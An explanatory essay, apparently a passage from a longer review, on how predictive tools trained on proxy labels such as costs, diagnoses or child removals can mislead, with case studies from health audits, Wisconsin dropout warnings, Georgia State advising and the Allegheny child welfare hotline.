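Illness is a matter of degree, and a model can treat it as a continuous quantity that is not observed directly. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, did this with the public data from the health audit. They used eight measures as signs of underlying health: the number of chronic conditions, blood pressure, blood sugar, anaemia, kidney function, cholesterol, total cost and avoidable cost. In their model, the patient's file predicts health, and health accounts for all eight measures. The model assumes that these relationships are linear and, once again, that the measures are independent given health.

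The researchers first tried a simpler repair. They trained a model to predict cost with race as an input, then gave everyone the same value for race when making predictions. Black patients still had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, and the gap was only slightly smaller than before. When the researchers predicted the hidden scale instead of cost, the gap largely disappeared.

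That result is not fully independent, because the number of chronic conditions was one of the eight measures that defined health, so the model did well partly on something it had learned to predict.

The model can also estimate how much a single measure differs between groups at the same level of health. White patients' costs were 21.9% higher (95% confidence interval 18.7% to 25.2%) than those of Black patients who were equally healthy according to the other measures taken together. If poor access to care makes several of these measures understate illness, the model will attribute part of that effect to better health.

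Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, show that a hidden-scale model gives a biased estimate of a treatment's effect if the treatment changes one of the measures by some route other than the outcome. The decision to enrol patients in a care programme can cause this bias if the programme raises costs through closer supervision. The problem is probably small for Boeschoten and colleagues, because they were not estimating the programme's effect and few patients in their data were enrolled. It would matter more in a clinic that enrolled half its patients.

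*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* relies on measures that the distortion doesn't affect. In one test on the Oregon data, the researchers used five indicators of physical and mental health as these measures and added an artificial error to the logarithm of hospital spending. The method estimated errors of 1, 5 and 10 as about 1.8, 4.3 and 7.7. The researchers describe this as accurate, but the method overstated the smallest error by about 80% and understated the largest by about 23%.

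### Building outside knowledge into the model

A Bayesian model starts with a *prior*, a statement of which values of an unknown quantity are plausible, and uses data to narrow them down. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) uses priors to supply information that the labels can't provide.

They tested this on diabetes, using a US health survey that records both diagnoses and blood sugar. Earlier research had estimated that, among people with diabetes, 16% of the insured and 29% of the uninsured are undiagnosed. These are the values of β for the two groups, as in the clinic example. If 14% of each group had diabetes, 11.8% of insured people and 9.9% of uninsured people would have a diagnosis, and a model trained on diagnoses would predict a lower risk for the uninsured.

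In Mikhaeil and colleagues' model, each person has a hidden severity. People have diabetes if their severity passes one threshold, but are diagnosed only if it passes a higher one, which is higher still for people without insurance. The model therefore assumes that nobody is falsely diagnosed and that the missed cases are mainly milder ones, whereas RW-SL assumes that every ill patient is equally likely to be missed.

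Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes. When insurance status was one of the inputs, the underestimate was worse for the uninsured. The Bayesian model's predictions were close to those of a model trained on the blood tests, and its predicted risks matched the actual rates for both insured and uninsured people. This match is better evidence of its performance than accuracy, which rose only from 85.8% to 86.2%, because a model that predicted no diabetes for anyone would be about 86% accurate.

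Somebody had to test people who had no diagnosis to produce the figures of 16% and 29%. The method therefore uses a validation sample from another study, and it works if the error rates are the same in both settings.

For crime, there are no comparable estimates to borrow. Mikhaeil and colleagues also simulated arrests in neighbourhoods with different levels of policing. The arrest data show how closely arrests follow policing, but not how much of that link comes from police catching more offenders and how much from people offending more. Any split fits the data equally well, so more arrest data wouldn't help. The Bayesian model did about as well as one trained on actual offending when its priors were centred on the true values, which the researchers knew because they had written the simulation. When the prior for the link between neighbourhood and offending was wrong, the model's errors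 again depended on where people lived. The researchers recommend a sensitivity analysis for cases like this.

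## Why accurate predictions may fail to improve outcomes

A school could correct every error in its labels and predict exactly which students will drop out without reducing the number who do. A prediction improves outcomes only if someone acts on it and the help works for the people the model identifies. A high risk of a bad outcome doesn't guarantee that anyone will act or that the help will work.

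### Three ways to rank four students

Suppose a school has one place in an advising programme and four candidates. The figures for each candidate come from many earlier students with identical records. The school chose at random which of those students to help.

| Student | Share helped in the past | Dropout risk without help | Dropout risk with help | Recorded dropout rate | Benefit of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
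| Ana | 90% | 80% | 50% | 53% | 30 points |
| Ben | 20% | 70% | 65% | 69% | 5 points |
| Cara | 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% | 40 points |
| Dan | 20% | 30% | 15% | 27% | 15 points |

A model trained on past records learns the recorded rate, which blends the risks with and without help. It ranks Ben first, although help does almost nothing for him. A model of the risk without help, which RW-SL estimates, ranks Ana first. Cara would gain the most from help, but neither model ranks her first.

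With two places, ranking by either the recorded rate or the risk without help would select Ana and Ben, so correcting for past help would not change who gets a place. Ranking by benefit from help would select Cara and Ana and prevent twice as many dropouts on average.

Benefit is harder to estimate than risk because it is the difference between two potential outcomes. If the two risk estimates have independent margins of error of 10 points, the margin for their difference is about 14 points, nearly as large as Dan's benefit.

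### Underestimating the people whom help had helped

Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases in which intervening cut the chance of a bad outcome by 90%. Without any intervention, 40% of cases would have ended badly, but past interventions had lowered the recorded figure to 17%. A model trained in the usual way on all cases scored better against the recorded outcomes than one trained only on cases without an intervention, but worse against the outcomes that would have occurred without intervention. The researchers knew those outcomes because they had generated the data.

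They then used more than 30,000 real calls to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to train two models, one on all the calls and the other only on calls that nobody investigated. Both models predicted whether someone would call about the child again within six months.

Here the researchers couldn't see what would have happened without an investigation, so they used *doubly robust* estimation. Suppose the agency investigated 80 of 100 similar calls, and a model gives all 100 a 30% risk of another call if nobody investigates. Of the 20 uninvestigated calls, 8 led to another call, 2 more than the model predicted. Those 20 represent all 100, so each counts five times, and the estimate rises by 10 points to 40%. With enough data, the method gives the right answer if either the model of risk or the model of who gets investigated is correct, provided there is no confounding.

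The usual model again looked better when judged by the recorded outcomes. The two models were about equal on uninvestigated calls alone. The model trained on uninvestigated calls did better on the doubly robust estimates, which also showed that the usual model underestimated the risk when a call is not investigated.

The researchers also compared the models' scores with social workers' later decisions. If social workers judge risk well, the children they placed outside the home should have had the highest scores and the screened-out cases the lowest. The model trained on uninvestigated calls produced that order. The usual model gave high scores to a larger share of the screened-out cases than of any other group. If the hotline investigated the half of calls with the highest scores, it would catch just over half of the cases that ended in placement using the usual model, and 73% using the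 model trained on uninvestigated calls. The AUROC for predicting placement was 0.48 for the usual model and 0.62 for the other.

An AUROC of 0.62 is still modest. Placement is also the agency's decision, so this check measures agreement with social workers, not whether the children were in danger. Nobody used either model on live calls, so the study provides evidence that predictions improved but doesn't show whether using them would make children safer.

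Recorded outcomes can also make a fair model look biased. Coston and colleagues imagine tutoring sessions that clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone with a tutor passes the exam. Suppose 40 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls would fail without a tutor, and 20 of those boys get one. A perfect model of who would fail without help flags 40 pupils of each sex. In the records, 20 of the 80 boys who passed look like false alarms, and none of the girls do. A developer who closed this gap by flagging fewer boys could deny tutoring to some who need it. In Coston and colleagues' experiments, standard fairness corrections could widen the gap between groups in errors at predicting risk without intervention.

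### When risk is a poor guide to benefit

Child welfare agencies have a duty to respond to the children in the most danger, so it is sensible for them to predict the risk each child would face without intervention. Other services select the people at highest risk because they assume these people will also benefit the most.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a US programme that required some unemployed people to attend training and job-search services. The programme used a model to select those likely to spend longest on benefits. In a 2003 study by Black and co-authors, the model predicted time on benefits better than earlier models in other states. But its predictions were generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

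The working paper also examines Cook County, Illinois, which for a time used risk scores to recommend supervision for defendants awaiting trial. Supervision seemed to prevent slightly more missed court dates among higher-risk defendants. But at similar levels of risk, its estimated effect was larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for black or white Hispanic defendants. These estimates are too rough to settle who should be supervised, but they mean the county couldn't assume that people with equal scores would benefit equally.

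### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, launched in 2012, predicts whether pupils in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. It uses more than 40 facts about each pupil and the pupil's school, and labels the risk low, moderate or high. The state recommends that schools attend to high-risk pupils first but lets the schools decide what help to give.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked the predictions for about 215,000 pupils. About 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. The scores consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating but ranked pupils well overall, with an AUROC of 0.80.

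To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers used a *regression discontinuity design*. The system labels pupils high-risk if their predicted chance of graduating, plus a small margin of error, is below 78.5%. Pupils just above and just below that cutoff are nearly identical except for the label, so a sudden difference in graduation rates there is probably due to the label.

| Change of label | Pupils compared | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
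|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

These results are uncertain, although they are often described as weak or null. About 11% of the roughly 65,000 pupils in each grade are labelled high-risk. If the estimate for pupils near the high-risk cutoff held for all labelled pupils, the label would produce about 340 extra graduates a year, but the interval runs from about 140 fewer to 830 more. The comparison also can't show how the label affects pupils far below the cutoff, who are at the highest risk.

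Error in the recorded outcome explains little of the failure, because schools know who graduated and graduation is what the state wanted to increase. The ranking's one clear fault was that it underestimated white pupils' chances more than non-white pupils'. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, the predicted chance of graduating was about 35% for white pupils and 60% for non-white pupils, so a school working down the list would reach the white pupils first. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may also have lacked the guidance and resources to turn warnings into effective help. Nobody can test this with their data, which don't record what help each pupil received. The schools may have done nothing new, offered help that didn't work, or helped pupils who had little to gain.

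Any help that worked for flagged pupils would also have made correct warnings look like false alarms, as successful investigations do at the hotline. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses school warning systems as an example of *outcome performativity*, in which a prediction changes the outcome it is about. The 2020–21 model for eighth-graders learned from five earlier year groups, three of which were in eighth grade after the scores became available. The pattern it learned therefore includes the effects of any help those pupils received.

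Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin may not need individual scores at all. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts, and within a school, the available data on individual pupils adds little to the prediction. The researchers argue that choosing pupils by school and district characteristics would raise graduation rates just as much. Perdomo told The Markup in 2023 that this would be a "much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". The argument assumes that help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate, which is plausible for extra school funding but less so for counselling. The researchers also warn against applying it to places such as New York City, where the population may be distributed very differently. The version of the study published at FAccT in 2025 has the same main conclusions.

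Trials of other school warning systems have been no more encouraging. In one cited by Perdomo and colleagues, which covered 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states, researchers randomly assigned about half the schools to adopt a system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades. Many of the schools had struggled to put the system into practice.

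### Eleven universities and one success

The best-known positive result comes from Georgia State University, where a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate from 61% to 68%. Georgia State was one of eleven universities in the same randomised trial. *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports that six years after the trial began, 70% of both the advised group and the comparison group had graduated. That analysis covered 10,037 students, all from low-income families or the first in their family to attend university.

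Georgia State's result, based on 964 students, was a secondary analysis. Rossman and colleagues tested two outcomes at each of 11 universities and called a result significant if its p-value was below 0.10, a lenient threshold. If the programme had no effect anywhere, about 2 of the 22 tests would be expected to pass by chance. At the University of California, Riverside, the share of students who had graduated or were still enrolled was significantly lower in the advised group, by five percentage points.

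The Georgia State figure may reflect more than chance. Its p-value was 0.018, and Georgia State was the only university to continue the programme for all six years. The others stopped after three, and some never managed to offer every part of it. Black students accounted for the gain. Their rate rose from 55% to 70%, while the rate for other students rose only from 68% to 69%. Black students had also received more of the advising. But Georgia State led the project and already worked in a similar way, so another university might gain less from running the programme for six years.

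Even if the gain is real, the trial can't show that the predictions caused it. The programme combined alerts from a risk model with personal degree plans and frequent meetings. Most of its advisers had 150 students or fewer, far below the usual number. The comparison group had ordinary advising, so the trial tested all of these together. A fair test of the model would have given both groups the same advisers and only one group the alerts.

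*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined what Georgia State's advisers did in 5,269 meetings over the first four years, about ten for each student in the programme. It tested whether students who looked alike in the administrative data had different outcomes if they received a particular kind of advice. If they did, advisers may have been using information that an algorithm didn't have. The advisers' notes mention, for example, a student with no permanent home and another whose health made it hard to walk between classes. Five kinds of advice were associated with different outcomes, and these made up about two-thirds of the actions advisers took.

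The test can't prove that advisers chose well. Some students asked for help with next term's timetable because they already planned to come back, which would produce the same pattern. Schechtman and colleagues also had neither the risk model's details nor its past predictions, so they couldn't assess how good its label was or whether the alerts had led advisers to the right students.

The Wisconsin study measured the effect of labeling students, while the Georgia State study measured the effect of giving them years of personal attention. Both counted graduations, so their results may differ more because of the help offered than because of how well the records captured success. The studies also differed in students' ages and in design, so comparing them can't establish this explanation.

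### Hiring and dismissing teachers

When teachers are evaluated, both the proxy and the decision can be wrong. A *value-added score* compares pupils' test results with those a statistical model predicted from their earlier marks, and attributes the average difference to the teacher. The score is a proxy for good teaching, but it leaves out whatever the test doesn't measure. Washington, D.C., has dismissed teachers partly on the basis of such scores. Guerdan and colleagues list unwarranted firings of teachers among the harms that biased target variables have contributed to.

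Hiring is closer to a pure forecasting problem than dismissal is. A school with one vacancy wants the applicant who would teach best if hired, so it has to predict only one potential outcome for each person, although its labels are selective because its records cover only the teachers it hired. To decide on a dismissal, the school must compare the teacher with the likely replacement. If the teacher's pupils score 2 points below expectation and the replacement's would score 3 points below, dismissing the teacher lowers results, even if the teacher's performance was measured accurately.

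A school may also want more from a teacher than good test results. Guerdan and colleagues discuss this problem as *omitted payoffs*, meaning goals that matter to the decision-maker but are missing from the label. A teacher who keeps frightened children coming to school could be the one the head most wants to retain, despite a low value-added score.

### Are forecasts ever enough?

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan dispute that it is legitimate to base consequential decisions about people on predictions of their future. Wisconsin's experience supports part of their case, because its model ranked pupils well but did not clearly improve graduation.

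The main counterargument dates from earlier, in 2015, when Kleinberg and co-authors described "prediction policy problems", decisions for which a good forecast is enough. Their example is deciding whether to take an umbrella. It assumes that the decision doesn't change the weather and that people already know what an umbrella does.

Some decisions that do change the outcome come close to this. To help Los Angeles County choose whom to offer money, researchers predicted who would become homeless. If the money always prevented homelessness, each person's benefit would equal their risk without it, and ranking by risk would be ideal. The same ranking would work if the money halved everyone's risk. Ranking by risk fails for the four students in the table because help cuts Cara's risk by two-thirds but Ben's by only a fourteenth.

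The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much is known about the action's effects. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so a forecast of who would miss court if released also estimates how many missed dates jail would prevent. It doesn't show whether preventing them is worth the loss of liberty. The effects of supervised release are uncertain and vary between people, so the same score is much less useful for deciding whom to supervise. Validating the score for one of these decisions doesn't validate it for the other.

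*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* takes a position between the two camps, although its provisional author list includes Guerdan and all four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*. It accepts that ranking by risk can be right, either because people think the worst-off should come first or because benefit is too hard to estimate. But it asks organisations to make that choice openly, and to judge a predictive system as they would any other policy change, by its effect on people's lives. It says they should compare the system with cheaper options, such as simple eligibility rules, and with paying for more places. According to theoretical work it cites, when places are very scarce, adding more usually does more good than improving how recipients are chosen.

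This is sound advice, but the evidence for it is thin and easy to overstate. The working paper's introduction reports the seven-point gain at Georgia State without mentioning that the full trial found no effect. Predicting benefit instead of risk also does not guarantee better results. In one large pilot, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the employment programme with the greatest estimated benefit for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

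## What people do with a score built on a proxy

The caseworkers who ignored the employment tool may have rejected good advice or recognized that it was bad. Researchers often decide which by checking whose predictions came true. But if the score predicts a proxy, researchers who use this check can count people as wrong for pursuing the target outcome.

Suppose call screeners at a child welfare hotline investigate 40 calls despite their low scores. Two years later, courts have removed 2 of the 40 children from their homes. The screeners were looking for children in danger, but if the label is removal, 38 of the 40 overrides look like mistakes. Perhaps only 5 of the children were in danger, and most of the visits achieved nothing. Or perhaps 30 were, and a relative or a drug treatment programme made the home safe enough for most of them to stay. The removal records are identical in both cases,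 so they can't show whether the screeners judged badly or the score predicted the wrong thing.

### What the Allegheny score predicts

Researchers have studied this problem most closely at the hotline in Allegheny County, which has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. The hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year and can investigate roughly 40% of them. A call screener talks to the caller, looks up the family's records and runs the tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20. The screener then recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. To screen out a call with a score of 18 or more, the supervisor must go through an override process and explain the decision in writing.

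According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the chance of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years of the call. The designers chose a distant outcome because screeners already look for immediate danger, and the score was meant to add information about longer-term risk.

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, give two more of the county's reasons for choosing removal. Removal may identify the children most at risk, and because it is so serious, it depends less on individual workers' habits than milder outcomes do. But they also note that many children at risk can stay at home if the family gets help, so an agency that looked only for likely removals could overlook the families it is best able to help.

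### What the call screeners said

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at the hotline. These workers mostly wanted to know whether a child was safe now. One said that the risk of removal within two years sometimes had "very little to do with immediate safety". Another worried that the agency's involvement would itself raise that risk, since "we're the only ones that can remove the children".

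In 2018 a deputy director at the county attributed the screeners' focus on the immediate allegation partly to distrust of the computer's score. Some screeners did distrust it, and one supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. But others objected to what the tool predicts, so a more accurate score would not have satisfied them. A third group accepted the longer view in principle but didn't know how to weigh it against the current allegation. *Sibyl* (2021) describes the same difficulty among screeners who tried a similar score in a simulated case review.

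The workers also misunderstood parts of the tool. The county had told them little about how it worked, to keep them from manipulating its inputs, so they taught themselves by betting on what a score would be or by running the tool with and without a particular relative. They correctly worked out that past referrals raise the score. But many also believed that adding people always raises it, when having more children lowers it. So a screener who discounts a high score because the family has many children is correcting for an error the tool doesn't make.

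Agreement with the score is also hard to interpret. Workers knew that an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often they overrode the highest scores, and some admitted to following the tool against their own judgement. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation, but researchers then watched the same person switch from screening a call out to screening it in after seeing a high score that was below the level for mandatory screen-in.

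Some staff followed the score reluctantly, but all four supervisors and some of the screeners used it willingly when they were unsure. One found it helpful for reports of a dirty house, because they suspected their own standards of housekeeping were affecting their view of the risk.

### What an override can reveal

An override is more informative when the worker gives a reason. The reasons in Kawakami and colleagues' interviews point to different faults.

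| Why the worker disagreed | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|
| The tool counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child | A wrong input |
| The score was low, but a relative who might be dangerous was visiting | Information the tool doesn't have |
| Separated parents kept reporting each other, which raised the score | An input that reflects the parents' dispute as well as danger to the child |
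| The score was high, but the only allegation was that a teenager was missing school | Possibly the label |

The first three would be problems even if removal were a perfect measure of danger. The fourth is the only case in which the tool might be right about removal and still be a poor guide to whether anyone should visit this week. A supervisor could check by asking a version of the Oracle Test: would the worker still screen out the call if they knew for certain that a court would remove the child within two years? If so, the worker is rejecting removal as the label, and if not, they think the prediction is wrong.

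The county already had a text box that could have collected such reasons, but workers doubted that anyone used what they wrote. The replies they got tended to explain why the score was right, and some workers stopped giving feedback. Overriding a high score also took more work than accepting it. The number of overrides therefore probably understates how often workers disagreed, and a fall in that number could mean they had given up.

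A technical fault let researchers test the workers' judgement without relying on removal records. For some calls, the tool displayed a miscalculated score, which researchers could later compare with the correct one. Kawakami and colleagues cite a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and co-authors, who found that workers reliably noticed and overrode these errors. This is good evidence that workers can tell when a score doesn't fit a family, but it doesn't show whether a correctly calculated score predicts the right outcome.

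*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior screeners investigated more calls than newer colleagues did, even among calls with the same score, and that newer screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely. The senior screeners may notice dangers that the others miss, or they may be too cautious, and removal records can't show which.

### Race, with and without the workers' discretion

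Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the hotline's decisions with those the tool would have made on its own. Based on the score alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The gap was 9 points when workers could depart from the score. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) repeated the calculations with updated county data and reached the same main conclusion. GroupLens' summary of the research, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), quotes a worker who said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

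The smaller gap shows that the tool's effect on families depends on how people use it, so an audit of the scores alone would have overstated the disparity in investigations. But a smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, because nobody knows how much the danger to children differs between the groups.

In research involving the tool's developers, Rittenhouse (2026) and co-authors used the tool's introduction to estimate how it changed decisions, and found that it narrowed the gaps between Black and white children in both investigations and removals. This is compatible with the findings of Cheng and colleagues, because the two studies made different comparisons. Cheng compared workers using the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse compared them with workers who didn't have it. The tool may have narrowed the gap by influencing the workers, who narrowed it further by not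 always following the tool. Rittenhouse also concludes from false positive and false negative rates that children of both races were better off. That conclusion is less secure, because those rates can only be calculated against a recorded outcome.

The county's earlier evaluation had the same limitation. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the investigation led to further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody called about the child again within two months. The first measure depends on what the agency chose to do, and the second depends on whether anyone noticed a problem and reported it.

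Two randomised trials of similar tools avoid some of these difficulties. In *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a trial with 4,681 cases, giving child protection workers a risk score reduced hospital admissions related to maltreatment. This is the most persuasive result in favour of such tools, because hospital admissions, unlike attempts to remove a child, aren't decided by the child protection agency. The trial also found that access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. But "low-risk" here means having a low score, so this finding depends on the score being accurate for those children.

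*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* describes the other trial, which covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them. The children had fewer later referrals for maltreatment, and the researchers found no sign that racial disparities widened. The fall in referrals is encouraging but ambiguous, since a child in foster care has left the home that people had been calling about. The rise in placements also makes such a tool harder to check. If high scores lead to more removals, a tool that predicts removal will look more accurate even if those children were in no greater danger.

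Neither trial tested the Allegheny tool itself. In its 2024 review of the research, the county described the tool as still in use. *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, the county's page about the review, contrasts the perceived effects of such tools with their measured effects. Interest elsewhere is growing. CAI's *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, an article by a technology vendor, presents Allegheny as the leading example and reports a new $6 million grant programme for demonstration sites.

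### Experiments that treat the label as the truth

Most experiments on how people use predictions take place online or in a laboratory, where researchers can vary one thing at a time. *Ground(less) Truth*, by Guerdan and colleagues, reviews 72 experiments in which people made decisions with the help of a prediction. The set began with an earlier survey of studies published between 2018 and 2021, to which the team added newer work.

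In 66 of the 72 (92%), the design assumed that the recorded label was the outcome of interest, that people and the model saw the same information, and that decisions didn't affect outcomes. None of these assumptions holds at the Allegheny hotline.

The other six studies each departed from this setup in one way. Two gave participants information about houses that the model didn't have, as in the house-price experiment described earlier. One, by Gordon and co-authors, let developers choose whose opinions should count when raters disagree about whether a comment is toxic. Another looked at selection bias in hiring. The remaining two examined omitted payoffs in court decisions, such as the value of a defendant's liberty. No study varied how decisions affect outcomes, and none examined several of these problems together.

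A technique that makes people more accurate in an experiment could make them worse at their jobs. One of the 66 studies tested whether people count jellybeans in a picture more accurately if they have to wait before seeing an algorithm's estimate. The number of jellybeans is a fact, so anything that brings people closer to it is an improvement. But suppose a new display at the hotline leads screeners to follow the score more often, and their accuracy at predicting removal rises from 70% to 75%. That increase could mean they have become better at judging danger, or that they have stopped acting on dangers that rarely lead to removal.

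The same doubt affects research on *algorithm aversion*, the finding that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. In the study that popularised the term, participants predicted how well business school applicants would do. The researchers defined success as an average of grades, classmates' respect and the prestige of the student's later employer. A participant who defined success differently might have had good reason to reject the algorithm's forecast, and the researchers could not have detected this. Guerdan and colleagues found no experiment that showed how to separate justified scepticism about a label from unjustified aversion to algorithms.

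They don't dismiss laboratory work. The jellybean result may well apply to similar tasks, such as estimating forest cover from satellite images. But a more realistic label would not make an experiment resemble an agency. For example, an online participant has no supervisor tracking their overrides. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) argues that organisational pressures, time limits and scarce resources shape how caseworkers decide, and that researchers need to spend time inside agencies to see this.

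### Learning from cases on which experts agree

If experts notice risks that the label leaves out, their past decisions might help correct it. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using those decisions as labels, but only for cases where nearly all the experts would agree.

Finding these cases is difficult because usually only one worker handles each call. The researchers first train a model to predict the workers' decisions instead of what happened to the child. If the model gives a probability of at least 95% that a worker would investigate a certain kind of call, and its probabilities are reliable, workers nearly always investigate such calls.

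That could still reflect one person's habit, for instance if one screener works every Sunday night and takes most calls of that kind. The second step estimates how much the prediction would change if each worker's past cases counted slightly more. The method keeps a case only if no worker has much influence on the prediction, or if the influence is spread over several workers and mostly shifts the prediction in the same direction.

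The third step combines the labels. Suppose workers investigated 97 of 100 similar calls about parents' drug use, and few of the children were later removed. If the calls pass both checks, those 97 get a positive label whether or not the child was removed. Calls outside the area of agreement keep their recorded outcome, and the final model learns from both kinds of label. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that this brings the labels closer to the target outcome on average if, in the cases where the experts agree, their decisions match the target more often than the recorded outcomes do.

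The method also helps with selective labels, because the workers' agreement provides a label for the kinds of calls they never investigate. But the method can't learn from what a worker hears on the phone. A decision that depends on a caller's tone is hard to predict from the file, so those cases rarely pass the first step.

The method was tested on emergency department records with twenty simulated experts. The recorded label was admission to hospital, but patients over 65 or in severe pain also needed priority. The table gives each model's AUROC, measured against true need.

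| How the simulated experts behave | Trained on admissions | Trained on experts' decisions | Trained on combined labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| They guess for one group of patients and are accurate for the rest | 0.796 | 0.544 | 0.858 |
| Half of them turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All of them turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| All of them turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

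The method still works when a bias isn't nearly unanimous, because the affected cases don't reach the 95% threshold. When every expert turns away every woman, the method can't distinguish their prejudice from expertise, and a model trained on the combined labels is much worse than one trained on admissions alone. An agency can look for warning signs by comparing how often the old and new models select each group. In the last row, the gap between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the simulations where the method worked. But a large shift can also mean that the new labels corrected an old bias, as a change of label did in the health audit, so someone who knows the field has to interpret it.

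De-Arteaga and colleagues then used 46,544 Allegheny calls from 2010 to 2014, before the tool existed. They trained one model on removals, one on workers' decisions and one on labels that combined the two. They also tested the models on two outcomes not used in training, whether the investigator substantiated the allegation and whether the family was offered services. The removal model did poorly at ranking families with these outcomes near the top of its list. The model of workers' decisions did much better on them but was far worse at predicting removal. The model trained on combined labels did much better than the removal model on the two additional outcomes and predicted removal about as well.

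This is some of the best evidence that the hotline's workers respond to real risks that the removal label misses. It isn't conclusive, because substantiation and services are also agency decisions, and the agency records them only for calls it investigates. If call screeners and investigators shared a belief, their agreement would look like confirmation even if the belief were wrong. The racial mix of the highest-scoring quarter of calls changed little. With the combined labels, 50.0% of those calls involved a Black child, compared with 48.8% with the removal label. De-Arteaga and colleagues say their results are not a recommendation to use the method in child welfare, which would need a broader assessment.

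### Training people to disagree well

The workers Kawakami and colleagues interviewed wanted to know more about the tool, and some of the same researchers began designing training with them. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes this work, including the need for the training to address the mismatch between the workers' short-term goals and the tool's long-term proxy.

Training usually aims for "appropriate reliance", which means following a model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. This standard is only as reliable as the label used to judge who was right. In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) propose aiming instead for *critical use*, which means weighing a prediction against relevant knowledge that the person has and the model lacks. Critical use concerns how people reach a decision, so a trainer can assess it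 without knowing the true outcome.

A randomised online experiment tested the idea in child maltreatment screening. Beginners practised making decisions with a model's help, at a faster pace than real work would allow and with no child at stake. With practice, their disagreements with the model came to resemble those of experienced workers. The beginners' written explanations suggest that they learned when to rely on the model's predictions by drawing on the written account of each case, which the model couldn't use.

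The result is promising for hotlines where new staff follow the score closely, but beginners who come to resemble experienced workers won't necessarily be right. Experienced workers in Allegheny had some mistaken beliefs about the tool, which beginners could pick up. The experiment also can't show whether the new habits would last in an office where a supervisor has to justify every override of a high score and an analytics team counts the overrides.

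## How to test a proxy without the true outcome

Developers choosing a label, like supervisors judging an override, have no record of the true outcome to check against. They can still collect evidence about the label, but the standard test of a predictive model doesn't provide any.

### A measurement model and a prediction model

Guerdan and colleagues divide the building of a predictive tool into two steps. The measurement model turns old records into an estimate of the target outcome for each past case. A *prediction model* then learns to forecast that estimate for new cases:

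estimated target outcome = measurement model (covariates, past decision, proxies)

prediction = prediction model (covariates)

The measurement model can use anything in the old files, including what happened after the decision and facts that the finished tool must leave out. The prediction model can usually use only what the clinic knows on the day of the decision.

Suppose the clinic counts patients as having needed care if they had high bills or at least three active diagnoses. That rule is its measurement model. The developers use it to label 10,000 old cases, train a prediction model on 8,000 of them, and find that the model agrees with the rule on 90% of the other 2,000. Even if the rule misses every ill patient who stayed at home, the model still agrees with it on 90% of the test cases, because the same rule labelled them.

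Every tool has a measurement model, and Guerdan and colleagues sort published methods by the one they assume.

| Method | What it takes as the target outcome | Bias it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Combining a model with human judgement (five papers) | The recorded label | None |
| Comparing lenient and strict judges | The recorded label | Selection bias |
| Predicting the outcome under one decision | The label that would be recorded under that decision | Intervention effects |
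| Learning from cases on which experts agree | The experts' decision where they agree, and the recorded label elsewhere | Measurement error and selection bias |
| Label-noise corrections, latent class analysis and the Hui-Walter method | One or more labels, with assumptions about their errors | Measurement error |

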